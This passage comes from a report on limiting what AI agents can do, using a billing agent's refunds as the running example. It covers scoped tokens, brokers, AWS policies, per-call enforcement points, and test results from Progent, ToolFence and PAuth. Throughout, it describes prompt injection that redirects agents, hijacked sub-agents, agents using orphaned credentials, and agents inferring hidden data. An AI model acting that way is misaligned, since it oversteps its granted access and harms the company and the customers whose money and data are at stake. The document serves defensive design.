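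Token exchange leaves the narrowing to the authorization server's policy. Macaroons, a kind of token that can carry added restrictions, build it into the token itself. The issuer has a secret key $K$ and uses HMAC, a function whose output nobody can feasibly compute without the key, to sign the token's identifier. Each added restriction, or caveat, produces a new signature from the previous one:

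$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier}), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, \text{caveat}_i).$$

The billing agent can add the caveat "payments only" and give the checker the token with the new signature, without contacting the issuer. To remove that caveat, the checker would need the previous signature, which it can't compute from the new one. The service that knows $K$ recomputes the chain of signatures and rejects a token whose signature doesn't match.

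### Protecting tokens and passwords from theft

Tying a token to one workload, meaning one running program, makes it less useful to a thief. DPoP, a standard for OAuth, does this with a pair of cryptographic keys. The program keeps the private key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each call, the program signs the type of request, the address and the time. The service checks that the key behind the signature matches the fingerprint, so someone who copies only the token from a log file can't use it.

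The program must still prove its identity when it first asks for a token. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs, gives each program a cryptographic identity document that renews automatically. The issuing software first checks which program is asking, for example by looking at the machine and account it runs under, so nobody has to store a password for the program.

Neither measure stops an agent from misusing its own token. Both also fail if the private key is stored in the same readable file as the token.

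Alternatively, a separate service called a broker can hold the secret and use it on the agent's behalf. The regulator's filing site, for example, may accept only a username and password. The billing agent sends its report to the broker along with its own short-lived token. The broker checks the token and the limits on the grant, logs in to the site, submits the report and returns the receipt. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't learn the password, because neither the model nor the program around it receives it.

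Such products are easy to find. In November 2026, Agent Security Index's product directory *Agent identity & authorization* listed 16 tools, including one from Aembit that it describes as keeping credentials for other systems out of agents.

A hijacked agent can still ask the broker to file a false report, and will succeed if the broker checks only the token. The broker is also a more valuable target than any one agent because it holds everyone's passwords. And the broker protects only the credentials a company has moved into it. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access, as the agent at PocketOS did.

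### How AWS layers the limits

Among the identities AWS distinguishes, the agent's role should set the broad limits on access, the temporary credentials for a call should set the limits for that operation, and the user's identity should set the limits that depend on the person.

The role has two limits of its own. Its policy lists what the agent may do, and a permission boundary sets a maximum that holds even if someone later widens the policy. A session policy then narrows the temporary credentials. A request succeeds only if every layer allows it:

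$$E = P_{\text{boundary}} \cap P_{\text{role}} \cap P_{\text{session}} \cap P_{\text{user}}.$$

Suppose the company moves the billing agent's database login into a refund service behind AWS's access controls. The service's URLs include the customer's number, so an AWS policy can limit a session to one customer. Ana asks the agent to refund a $90 overcharge to customer 4471.

| Layer | What it allows |
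|---|---|
| Permission boundary | Any call to the billing services, but no changes to AWS permissions |
| Role policy | Reading invoices and creating refunds for all 20,000 customers |
| Session policy | Reading invoices and creating refunds for customer 4471, for 15 minutes |
| Ana's permissions | Reading invoices and creating refunds for the 3,000 customers her desk handles |
| All four together | Reading invoices and creating refunds for customer 4471, for 15 minutes |

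If text in the ticket leads the agent to try to refund customer 5120, whom Ana's desk also handles, only the session policy blocks the refund. Without that policy, the agent could refund any of the 3,000 customers. If an engineer mistakenly gives the agent's role permission to edit AWS roles, the permissions boundary prevents the agent from using it.

The result depends on what fills in the session policy. If the model supplies the customer number, a hijacked model can supply 5120. Ordinary code should copy the number from the ticketing system before the model reads the ticket.

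Ana's permissions likewise matter only if the refund service checks them. AWS offers a gateway that sits between agents and their tools and passes on the user's identity, but the gateway runs under a single role that must include every permission its tools need. If the service ignores the user's identity, it gives Ana and the head of finance the same access. Microsoft therefore recommends that each downstream system check roles and scope on every call rather than trust the program that forwarded it.

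AWS policies can include conditions such as the time of day, the region or the network a request comes from. These would stop someone from using stolen credentials elsewhere, but they would not stop the agent from issuing a wrong refund from its usual server during office hours.

### Do these measures hold against a hijacked agent?

Dantuluri and Sundi tested such measures together. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model outputs and can copy credentials and replay network traffic, but that the servers that issue and check tokens can be trusted. They considered four attacks: persuading an agent to misuse authority it has, replaying a stolen token, gaining permissions the task doesn't need, and taking over a sub-agent that has too much access.

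Dantuluri and Sundi first built a typical agent system, in which one broad token passes unchanged to every sub-agent and tool and the model decides what is permitted. All four attacks succeeded against it. They then examined three common agent libraries and the authorization rules of MCP. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. By default, the libraries met none of the eight requirements derived from the attacks, and MCP met some of them in part. None of the libraries is presented as an authorization system, so the finding is mainly a warning to developers who assume that one of them is.

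The researchers also compared the requirements with nine existing standards and token formats:

| Requirement | What provides it directly |
|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit (a similar token) |
| Authority that only narrows | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tokens bound to one workload | SPIFFE, DPoP, mutual TLS (certificates on both sides of a connection) |
| Short-lived credentials | OAuth, OpenID Connect (a sign-in standard built on it), Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
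| Automatic replacement of keys | SPIFFE |
| Revocation that reaches every enforcement point | None |
| A complete, tamper-evident log | None |
| Decisions made outside the model | OAuth, macaroons, Biscuit, if the company deploys them that way |

No standard provides everything, and none combines narrowing, binding and a short lifetime in one token for each hop between agents. The table's ratings depend on judgment, and the researchers' two tables disagree about MCP. One gives it partial credit for replacing keys and for revocation but none for logging, and the other does the reverse.

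To fill the gap, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines that issues a new token at each hop and checks every tool call. It blocked the four attacks, withstood 11 attacks on its own design, and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. They then simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent with an ordinary bearer token could take all 8,100 actions, while one with a token from the broker could take 1.5 on average. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, too short a delay to justify skipping it.

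The 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks the researchers generated, so it is less impressive than it looks. It shows that the broker enforced the limits it received and that those limits don't grow with the company, but not that anyone can define real tasks that narrowly. A script is a fair stand-in for a hijacked model, but it can't show whether a working agent would finish its job with 1.5 permitted actions or keep requesting more.

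The result for misused authority also overstates the broker's protection. The researchers define these attacks as ones in which the agent is authorized and only the use is unintended. A broker that checks authority can block misuse that falls outside the delegated sub-task, but if the attacker wants something the sub-task includes, the token is valid and the call goes through. The broker failed one test, as its designers expected, when a stolen token worked for an attacker who could also present the victim's workload identity. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on these principles, and they haven't released the broker's code.

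### What the standards require so far

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Dantuluri and Sundi, it also requires each token to specify the server it is for, so a token for the ticketing server shouldn't work at the staff directory. The revision's list of changes forbids clients from reusing their credentials with a different authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These rules matter because, as Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, a single request can involve a user, several programs and more than one organisation. But MCP has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent passes it to another, and no way to trace that authority back through the agents.

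Many servers don't reach even that standard. The preceding revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), made authorization optional and advised against applying its rules to servers that exchange data with a program on the same machine. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, covered 7,973 live servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. All 119 of the OAuth servers it tested had at least one flaw. The study came out before the July revision, but a new specification doesn't fix servers already running.

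NIST is further from a finished standard. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards to agents. These standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts. They ask basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and how to handle authority delegated by a user. They exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. They plan to produce a practice guide with working examples.

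The August post named some pieces that could help, including Transaction Tokens, a specification in development for carrying a narrowing set of permissions through a chain of people and agents. A second post followed on 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). These are blog posts, which a company can follow but can't certify a product against. The project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the demonstration as a potential project and was still inviting comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre.)

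The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence", and the page uses "SI agents" for what the February paper called AI agents. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to adopt the term without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November. A search for recent US guidance may therefore need both "AI agents" and "SI agents".

### What a narrow credential still allows

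Scopes often grant more access than a task needs, as with Railway's tokens and Gmail's scopes. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains sign-in standards, told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems whose use and deployment are "still maturing".

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a token carry details such as an amount or an account instead of a broad label. The billing agent's token could then allow one refund of up to $1,000 to customer 4471. The company can make its own refund service enforce those limits, but not the regulator's site, which will still accept anything the login permits.

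Even that token would allow a $900 refund for a $90 overcharge. The request names the right customer, the amount is under the limit, Ana may issue refunds, and the token is valid for another ten minutes. Catching the mistake requires a separate check that compares the requested amount with the invoice before the money is sent.

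## How well does checking each action work?

A $900 refund for a $90 overcharge can be within every limit in the billing agent's token. To stop such a refund, the company needs an enforcement point that checks each tool call against a policy and allows or refuses it before it takes effect. In published tests, enforcement points block most attacks on agents. The source of the policy largely determines how many attacks they block and how much ordinary work they also block.

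### Where the check sits

A company can put the enforcement point in the program around the model, in a gateway between that program and the tools, or in the service that carries out the action. A check in the program is the easiest to install, but an attacker who takes over the program can switch it off. A gateway can cover many agents, as long as they have no other route to the tools. A check in the service is the hardest to bypass, but the company can add one only if it controls the service. It can add one for refunds but not for the regulator's filing site, where it would need a gateway.

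The enforcement point receives the tool's name, its arguments and the agent's identity, and it can look up records such as invoices. How much it can check depends on the tool's arguments. `create_refund` has separate fields for the customer, the invoice and the amount, so a rule can compare them with the invoice record. A tool that runs any SQL command has a single free-text field, and a rule that matches on wording will miss some harmful commands. Replacing the general tool with a narrow one often helps more than refining the rule.

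The check has to be outside the model because a model that misreads its task can also misread its limits. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without six written rules for handling protected data. The rules cut the share of trials in which an agent's final answer contained an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules, and forbidden changes fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. The rules mostly reduced what agents disclosed, with less effect on what they read or did. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages didn't solve this either, because the review came after the tools had run.

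Hiding a tool from the agent isn't enough if the agent can still call it. The service's credential should also stay behind the enforcement point, as it would with a broker, or the agent could use it to bypass the check.

### One refund, from request to log entry

Suppose customer 4471 has paid a $90 invoice twice. Before the model reads the ticket, ordinary code looks up the customer and the invoice, confirms that they belong together, and fills in a standard policy:

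```yaml
ticket: 20417
default: refuse
allow:
  tool: create_refund
  customer: 4471
  invoice: 8812
  pay_to: original card
  amount: at most (paid - due)    # 180 - 90 = 90
  calls: 1
```

The refund then goes through these steps:

1. The model misreads the ticket and writes a call to refund $900.
2. The program around the model sends the call to the enforcement point with the agent's token. The enforcement point takes the agent's identity from the token and ignores anything the model wrote about who it is.
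3. The enforcement point compares each field with the policy. The billing database shows $180 paid on a $90 invoice, so it refuses the call and returns the reason.
4. The model corrects the amount to $90 and tries again.
5. Every field now matches. The enforcement point marks the one permitted call as used and forwards the refund. It checks and marks in a single step, so that two simultaneous calls can't both pass.

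The log shows both attempts:

```text
14:02:11  billing-agent for ana.ruiz  create_refund  4471  8812  $900.00
          REFUSED  amount over $90.00
14:02:19  billing-agent for ana.ruiz  create_refund  4471  8812  $90.00
          ALLOWED  call 1 of 1, refund 5512
```

If the enforcement point can't read the policy or reach the database, it should refuse the action. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests permissions that people have reviewed for each task, using an external policy checker that refuses the action whenever a decision is missing or malformed.

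Designs differ in how much information they give the agent about a refusal. A reason helps the agent correct a mistake, but it can also reveal sensitive information. "Amount over $90" is harmless, but "you may not read this employee's disciplinary file" discloses that the file exists. Millstone and colleagues' system returns only a general failure message.

### Rules over tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) expresses a policy as a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as the recipient being on a list or the amount being below a limit. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows. A refusal can end the run, bring in the user, or return an error so that the agent can try something else.

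An organisation can write rules by hand that apply to every task. Since nobody can write a new policy for every request, a language model adds rules for the task at hand and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A proposed policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another, makes this comparison. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in a colleague's email. The initial policy allows the agent only to find that email. In it, the colleague asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack, and someone approves. One of the emails contains a planted instruction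 to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, that would expand the policy, so the approver can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading tool results that contain text planted to redirect them. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that an attack succeeds only if the tool calls and the final state of the simulation show that the agent did what the attacker wanted. The benchmark's first version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Its scores from that year are now out of date, and its designers called the attacks "relatively simple" even at the time.

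With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The results therefore show how well a model writes policies and provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. A policy that the model wrote at the start and never changed cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything an attacker could alter. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have to review few of them.

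*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious text in a tool result could lead the model to loosen them. In the current version of Progent, the model can't loosen a policy without approval. The guarantees still depend on the policies being correct and complete, because the solver can prove that one policy is narrower than another but not that either suits the task.

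### Policies fixed before the agent reads untrusted text

If the model that writes the policy never reads the attacker's text, the text can't influence the policy. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype based on this idea. A separate model receives the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as folder names and email addresses. It writes limits on each tool and gives a reason for each limit, and ordinary code enforces the limits.

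In a test, researchers planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. That exception shows the design's main weakness. The policy writer can't read the emails, so it can't tailor the policy to the tasks they contain and has to allow too much or too little.

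The researchers' own sample policy shows how a model can get a rule slightly wrong. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the stated reason is that recipients must be on the company's list of users, but the rule accepts any address containing "@work.com". That includes people who aren't on the list and some addresses at other domains. A busy reviewer who read only the reason would approve the rule.

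Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, have each service work out for itself which call to expect. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of a task and every service involved receives it. Suppose Ana signs "refund customer 4471 whatever they overpaid on invoice 8812". A model at the refund service translates this into an expected call:

```text
create_refund(4471, 8812, paid(8812) - due(8812))
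```

Ana's text doesn't give the refund amount, so the refund service needs trustworthy figures to calculate it. The billing database signs the figures it returns, and the agent passes them on but can't alter them. The refund service subtracts $90 from $180 and accepts only a $90 refund. If a call doesn't match, PAuth prompts the user about that specific call.

To test this, Sharma and colleagues ran 100 tasks based mostly on AgentDojo, then sent 634 calls with a changed amount or recipient, an unnecessary tool, or a skipped condition. PAuth stopped all of them. This is good evidence that the comparison works, but weaker evidence about the translation, because the tasks were mostly short and unambiguous. Sharma and colleagues argue that a bad translation would nearly always cause an extra question rather than a breach, since a breach would require the translation to match an attacker's account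 number by chance. That holds for account numbers but not for conditions. If Ana asks for a refund "only if the second payment has cleared" and the model leaves out the condition, the service will accept a refund she didn't authorize.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, control where each sensitive value comes from. An isolated model reads the user's request and the company's own descriptions of its tools, then writes a list of permissions. For a payment, a permission might be:

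```yaml
tool: send_money
recipient: exact value in the user's request
amount: exact value in the user's request
uses: 1
```

A permission can also require that a value come from a specific field of a specific tool's result, such as the payee on a bill that the user named. Ordinary code then checks every call. If the agent needs a permission that isn't on the list, another isolated model decides whether to add it.

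With Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero. Two rival defences, CaMeL and AttriGuard, also reached zero in the same test, so AgentDojo no longer separates the best systems. AgentLAB is harder because its attacks are spread over several records, which makes the harmful step look like a normal part of the job. ToolFence cut the success rate of AgentLAB's attacks on the same model from 76.3% to 29.4%. In some of the failures, the attack got the reviewing model to approve permissions that were too broad.

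The value checks prevent many attacks. When the researchers removed them in a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. In another experiment, they collected 285 proposed actions that the agent wasn't authorized to take. Checking only the tool let 254 through. Adding a check on the source of the values reduced that to 231, adding a check on the stage of the task reduced it to 118, and adding a limit on the number of uses reduced it to five. The researchers had added out-of-order and repeated actions to the set themselves, so the size of the last two drops partly depends on what they chose to add.

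All five remaining failures came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking the source of a value can't help when the source is the request itself. The billing agent's requests come from customers, so if a model derived the policy from the ticket, a customer could in effect write their own permissions. The company has to write the standard refund policy itself and take only a customer and an invoice number from the ticket, as in the example above.

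### Checking what comes back

An enforcement point can also remove data from a tool's reply before the model reads it. Millstone and colleagues, of the data company Redpanda, describe a gateway that checks each outgoing call and filters the reply. The person responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. An agent's developers can add a second policy, but it can only narrow the first. Ruth Hallam's limits on refunds could be the owner policy, and the billing agent's developers could tighten them without asking her.

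The researchers ran 3,621 trials with four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. Agents failed in 57.6% of trials with only the six written rules and in 0.2% when they also had the gateway. When the researchers gave each family of related tasks equal weight, the gateway reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. Against an attacker who adapted to the agent's replies, the failure rate was 74.9% without the gateway and 0.9% with it.

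When the system only refused calls and filtered records, Claude Sonnet avoided failure in just 46.7% of trials, because a permitted record could still contain a secret. Removing sensitive fields raised the rate to 69.4%. Masking values and restricting which fields the agent could change raised it to 88.6%, and masking credentials within the remaining text raised it to 100%.

The gateway depends on a precise description of what each tool returns, and most tools don't have one. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234 declared their output structure. Someone has to write the missing descriptions and keep them accurate, because the policy can't control a field that the description omits.

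### When permitted calls add up

If the enforcement point checked only the register's general limits, a hijacked agent could still pay out $5,000 a day in refunds too small to need a supervisor. It could also split a $1,000 refund to one customer into five parts so that no supervisor sees it. A limit on the total for each invoice would catch the unearned refunds. If $r_i$ are the refunds issued so far on an invoice, including the one requested, the rule is

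$$\sum_i r_i \le \text{paid} - \text{due}.$$

The total has to include refunds by other agents and by clerks, so the billing database is the best place to keep it.

Refunds are easier to control than information because they can be added together. In Millstone and colleagues' tests, one agent couldn't see a hidden email field but could filter records by it. It tried a series of filters and reported how many records matched each one, which revealed part of the field's contents. The gateway allowed every query and removed the field from every reply. Researchers on statistical databases have known about this problem for decades. Less precise counts or a limit on the number of queries might help, but the study tested neither. In four other trials, agents worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format.

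Combinations of tools cause similar problems, such as when an agent can both read customer records and send email. A company can remove one of those abilities, or hold outgoing messages for approval once the agent has read something private. Holding messages this way requires the enforcement point to keep a record of the agent's earlier actions. Conseca checks each action alone, and Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it would miss an agent that floods an inbox with individually harmless emails.

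Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Some newer systems keep a history of each session. According to Zhou and Zhang, the guarantee of one such system, Bounded Agents, assumes that its restrictions are adequate and that it decides on actions one at a time. The second assumption fails if several copies of the billing agent issue refunds at once, each with its own counter.

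### Effects beyond the check

A call can also be harmless when it is checked but cause harm later, as when the billing agent writes a ticket that the IT agent acts on. The IT agent therefore needs its own check. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that control web requests or processes on the machine, which can cover effects that a check on tool calls misses. For example, when Progent runs as a separate proxy, it misses calls to some agents' built-in tools because those calls never pass through it.

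Another problem is that circumstances can change between the check and the action. The enforcement point may allow a $90 refund at 2 p.m., but the money doesn't leave until the nightly payment run. If the customer's bank reverses the duplicate payment at 5 p.m., the company no longer owes the refund. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes giving the agent's current authority a version number. The number changes whenever that authority changes, and the system rejects a queued action with an outdated number just before it would take effect. Shajari tested this only with simulated trades. For refunds, the company could get much the same protection by comparing the amount paid with the amount due again when the payment run starts.

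Instructions can also change partway through a task. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who books flights for two passengers and then changes the date for one of them. The system records which permissions depend on which facts, so it cancels only that passenger's choice of flight and keeps everything the user approved for the other. If the new fare is $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the system asks the user only about that limit. Similarly, if Ana corrects the invoice number in the middle of a refund, the system should recalculate the $90 limit from the new invoice.

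### Do tight limits make agents less useful?

The most common practical objection to such checks is that an agent whose actions are often refused isn't worth having. A crude policy can have this effect. When Tsai and Bagdasarian blocked every action that changes anything, their agent completed none of its 20 tasks, since all of them required a change. Better policies reduce task completion by less, though the amount varies. The rows below come from different tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

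| System and test | Tasks completed without the check | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20 file and email tasks | 14.0 of 20 | 12.0 of 20 |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max, AgentDojo without attacks | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max, AgentDojo under attack | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| Redpanda's gateway, four models, 71 Jira and ServiceNow tasks | 79.1% | 60.9% |

ToolFence raised completion under attack because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often fails to finish its own task.

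The 18-point drop in completion with Redpanda's gateway may be mostly intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy was supposed to refuse or hold for approval. If the agents without the gateway completed all 12, those tasks would account for about 17 of the 18 points. Millstone and colleagues also measured how many tasks agents completed without a leak or a forbidden change, as judged partly by another model. By that measure, completion rose from 22.0% to 58.9% with the gateway. The tests can't show how often the gateway would refuse ordinary, harmless work, because only five of the tasks were meant to pass through it unchanged.

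Li and colleagues did measure false refusals, and ToolFence accepted all 227 legitimate actions in their sample. But when ToolFence could not add permissions during a task, completion under attack in the Llama test on ASB fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was worse than with no defence. PAuth handled 71 of its 100 tasks without a question to the user when the researchers kept AgentDojo's original wording, and all 100 once they had filled in missing details. In practice, someone has to supply those details, and if the agent does it, the user has to check them.

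Delay seems a smaller obstacle. ToolFence increased the average task time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, while CaMeL, which runs the whole task through a restricted interpreter, took 81.7 seconds in the same test. PAuth's translation costs every service involved between $0.002 and $0.038 per task. Millstone and colleagues didn't measure how much delay their gateway adds, but it makes no extra model calls.

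These results suggest that agents become less useful mostly because it is hard to predict what a task will require. That is less of a problem for the billing agent, which issues the same kind of refund many times a day. The company can write the policy once, test it on old tickets, and correct it when it blocks a legitimate refund.

### Would better-behaved models make the checks unnecessary?

Models have become harder to hijack, so one could argue that a company should rely on a better model instead of policies. Shi and colleagues' results give this view some support. Without any added defence, attacks succeeded in 6.8% of AgentDojo cases against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 39.9% against GPT-4o, and newer models may do better still. A good model also avoids many mistakes that no rule anticipates.

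But Progent reduced the 6.8% further, to 0.5%, and the difference matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds would be about 51% for $p = 0.068$ and 5% for $p = 0.005$. Real attempts aren't independent, since some attacks always fail and others nearly always work. Ten attempts is still a realistic number, because anyone can send a billing desk ten tickets.

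A well-behaved agent can also break company rules it doesn't know about. It can't learn from a ticket that refunds over $200 need a supervisor's approval or that a certain field is confidential, so it can break both rules while doing exactly what the customer asked. Companies put refund limits on honest clerks for the same reason. A better model should run into the limits less often and write better policies for tasks nobody anticipated, which would make the checks less of a burden. It might also justify looser rules for reading public help articles. But comparing a refund with the invoice takes only one database lookup, so the company would probably gain little by skipping it.

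## Which writes and filings need a person's approval?

An enforcement point can compare a refund with an invoice because both are numbers in a database, but it can't judge whether a report to the regulator describes the month fairly. A person has to read that report before it goes out. People are slow, and they review requests less carefully the more often an agent asks, so a company has to choose the few actions that need their approval. In most cases, it can choose by considering whether it can undo an action's effect and how far that effect reaches.

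### Can the company undo it, and how far does it reach?

An action's reach covers how many people and records it affects, how much money it moves, and whether its effects extend outside the company. Several agent designs already use some version of both tests. The Microsoft research prototype described in *Magentic-UI* (2025) has a model require approval for any action that is irreversible or could affect other people. Anthropic combined the two tests in one scale to grade the harm done by its coding agent, Claude Code. The scale in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 0 to a reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 to irreversible harm across a company.

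Some actions are too dangerous even to put to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends refusing those first, then allowing low-risk actions automatically, and sending a person only what remains. For the billing agent, the result might be:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | How far does it reach? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a ticket | Yes | One ticket | The agent |
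| Refund $200 or less | Until the nightly payment run | One customer | The agent, within its daily limit |
| Refund more than $200 | Until the nightly payment run | One customer, but more money | A billing supervisor |
| Draft the monthly report | Yes | Nobody outside the company | The agent |
| Submit the monthly report | No | The regulator and anyone who relies on the report | A compliance officer |
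| Add someone to a billing group | The membership, but not what the person has read | Every ticket and invoice the group can open | The billing manager |
| Change the price on every invoice | Only in part, once customers have paid | 20,000 customers | Nobody; the agent has no permission |
| Delete a table | Only from a backup | Every customer | Nobody; the agent has no permission |

How easily an action can be undone depends on timing as well as on the action itself. A refund is easy to cancel the same afternoon but hard to recover the next morning. A company can therefore often delay an action instead of requiring approval, as Railway did for deletions after the PocketOS incident. Amazon instead chose peer review after its Kiro outage. A delay gives people hours to notice a mistake, whereas a reviewer has to spot it when the request is made. But a delay helps only if someone checks the pending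 actions before it ends.

An agent's model can't be relied on to decide when to ask for approval. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models pairs of short scenarios meant to differ in one feature, such as whether a file would go to the Trash or be permanently deleted. Making the action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, though these figures are rough because about half the pairs that tested stakes or reversibility also changed something else. Letting other people see the result, which extends the action's reach, made almost no difference.

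The models also stopped to ask less often when doing the task themselves than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. Three of the models chose correctly at least 97% of the time when given an explicit written policy. Clear written rules therefore help, but the enforcement point still has to apply them.

### Limits inside the database

A company can set limits that make approval unnecessary for most database writes. It can start by using separate logins for the agent's reads and writes. The agent spends most of its time reading, often text that customers wrote, and it can't change any data with a read-only login. The enforcement point can hold the write login and use it only for refunds.

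These commands set up the refund task in PostgreSQL:

```sql
-- Once the agent's other jobs have their own grants,
-- remove the role that gives it 40 tables
REVOKE billing_role FROM billing_agent;

-- Reading
CREATE ROLE billing_agent_read LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, status)
  ON tickets TO billing_agent_read;
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, due, paid)
  ON invoices TO billing_agent_read;

ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
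CREATE POLICY others ON invoices
  TO billing_role, refund_function USING (true);
CREATE POLICY open_ticket ON invoices
  FOR SELECT TO billing_agent_read
  USING (EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM tickets t
                 WHERE t.customer_id = invoices.customer_id
                   AND t.status = 'open'));

-- Writing
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION create_refund(bigint, numeric) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION create_refund(bigint, numeric) TO billing_agent;
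```

The reading login has access to four columns of the invoices table, and row-level security limits which rows it can read. PostgreSQL adds the policy's condition to every query, so even a request for all invoices returns only those of customers with an open ticket. Once an administrator turns on row-level security, ordinary accounts without a policy can't read any rows, so the `others` policy has to cover the staff and the refund function.

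The writing login can't access any table directly and can only call `create_refund`, a stored function that takes an invoice number and an amount. The function runs with the privileges of its owner, an account called `refund_function` that can only read tickets and invoices and add refunds. The function enforces the limits in the register entry for refunds and keeps the total refunded on each invoice within the overpayment. It then adds one row and marks it as waiting for a supervisor if the amount requires approval. The payment run skips any row with that mark.

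Like the enforcement point, the function must not let two simultaneous calls use the same allowance. It also has to reject negative amounts, because a refund of minus $4,000 would lower the day's total and allow another $4,000 in refunds.

PostgreSQL has no general setting that limits how many rows a command can change. `create_refund` avoids this problem by adding only one row per call. For larger jobs, such as the year-end totals, a trigger can count the changed rows and cancel the command if there are more than expected. Row-level security doesn't apply to TRUNCATE, which empties a table, so the agent must never have that privilege.

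The invoice policy still lets the agent read customer 5120's invoices while it works on customer 4471's ticket, if 5120 also has a ticket open. A stricter policy could compare each row's customer number with one stored in the database session. That works only if ordinary code sets the stored number and the agent can't run its own SQL, because any database login can change such a setting.

When the agent does need to delete a row, it can mark the row as deleted and have a scheduled job under another account remove it 30 days later. Backups also need separate credentials, preferably in a different cloud account with storage that blocks deletions until a set date, because an agent that can delete both the database and its backups could make the loss irreversible. Restoring a backup can't undo a payment or an email that has already been sent. Restoring the whole database to an earlier time would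 also erase every legitimate payment recorded since, so administrators usually restore a copy and recover the missing rows from it.

### Drafting a report and submitting it

Submitting a report to a regulator is also a write, but the regulator holds the record, so the company can't undo the submission by restoring a backup. A correction leaves the original in the regulator's files. A wrong total is a false statement by the company to a public authority, even if a program produced it. In some cases a named official has to certify the contents.

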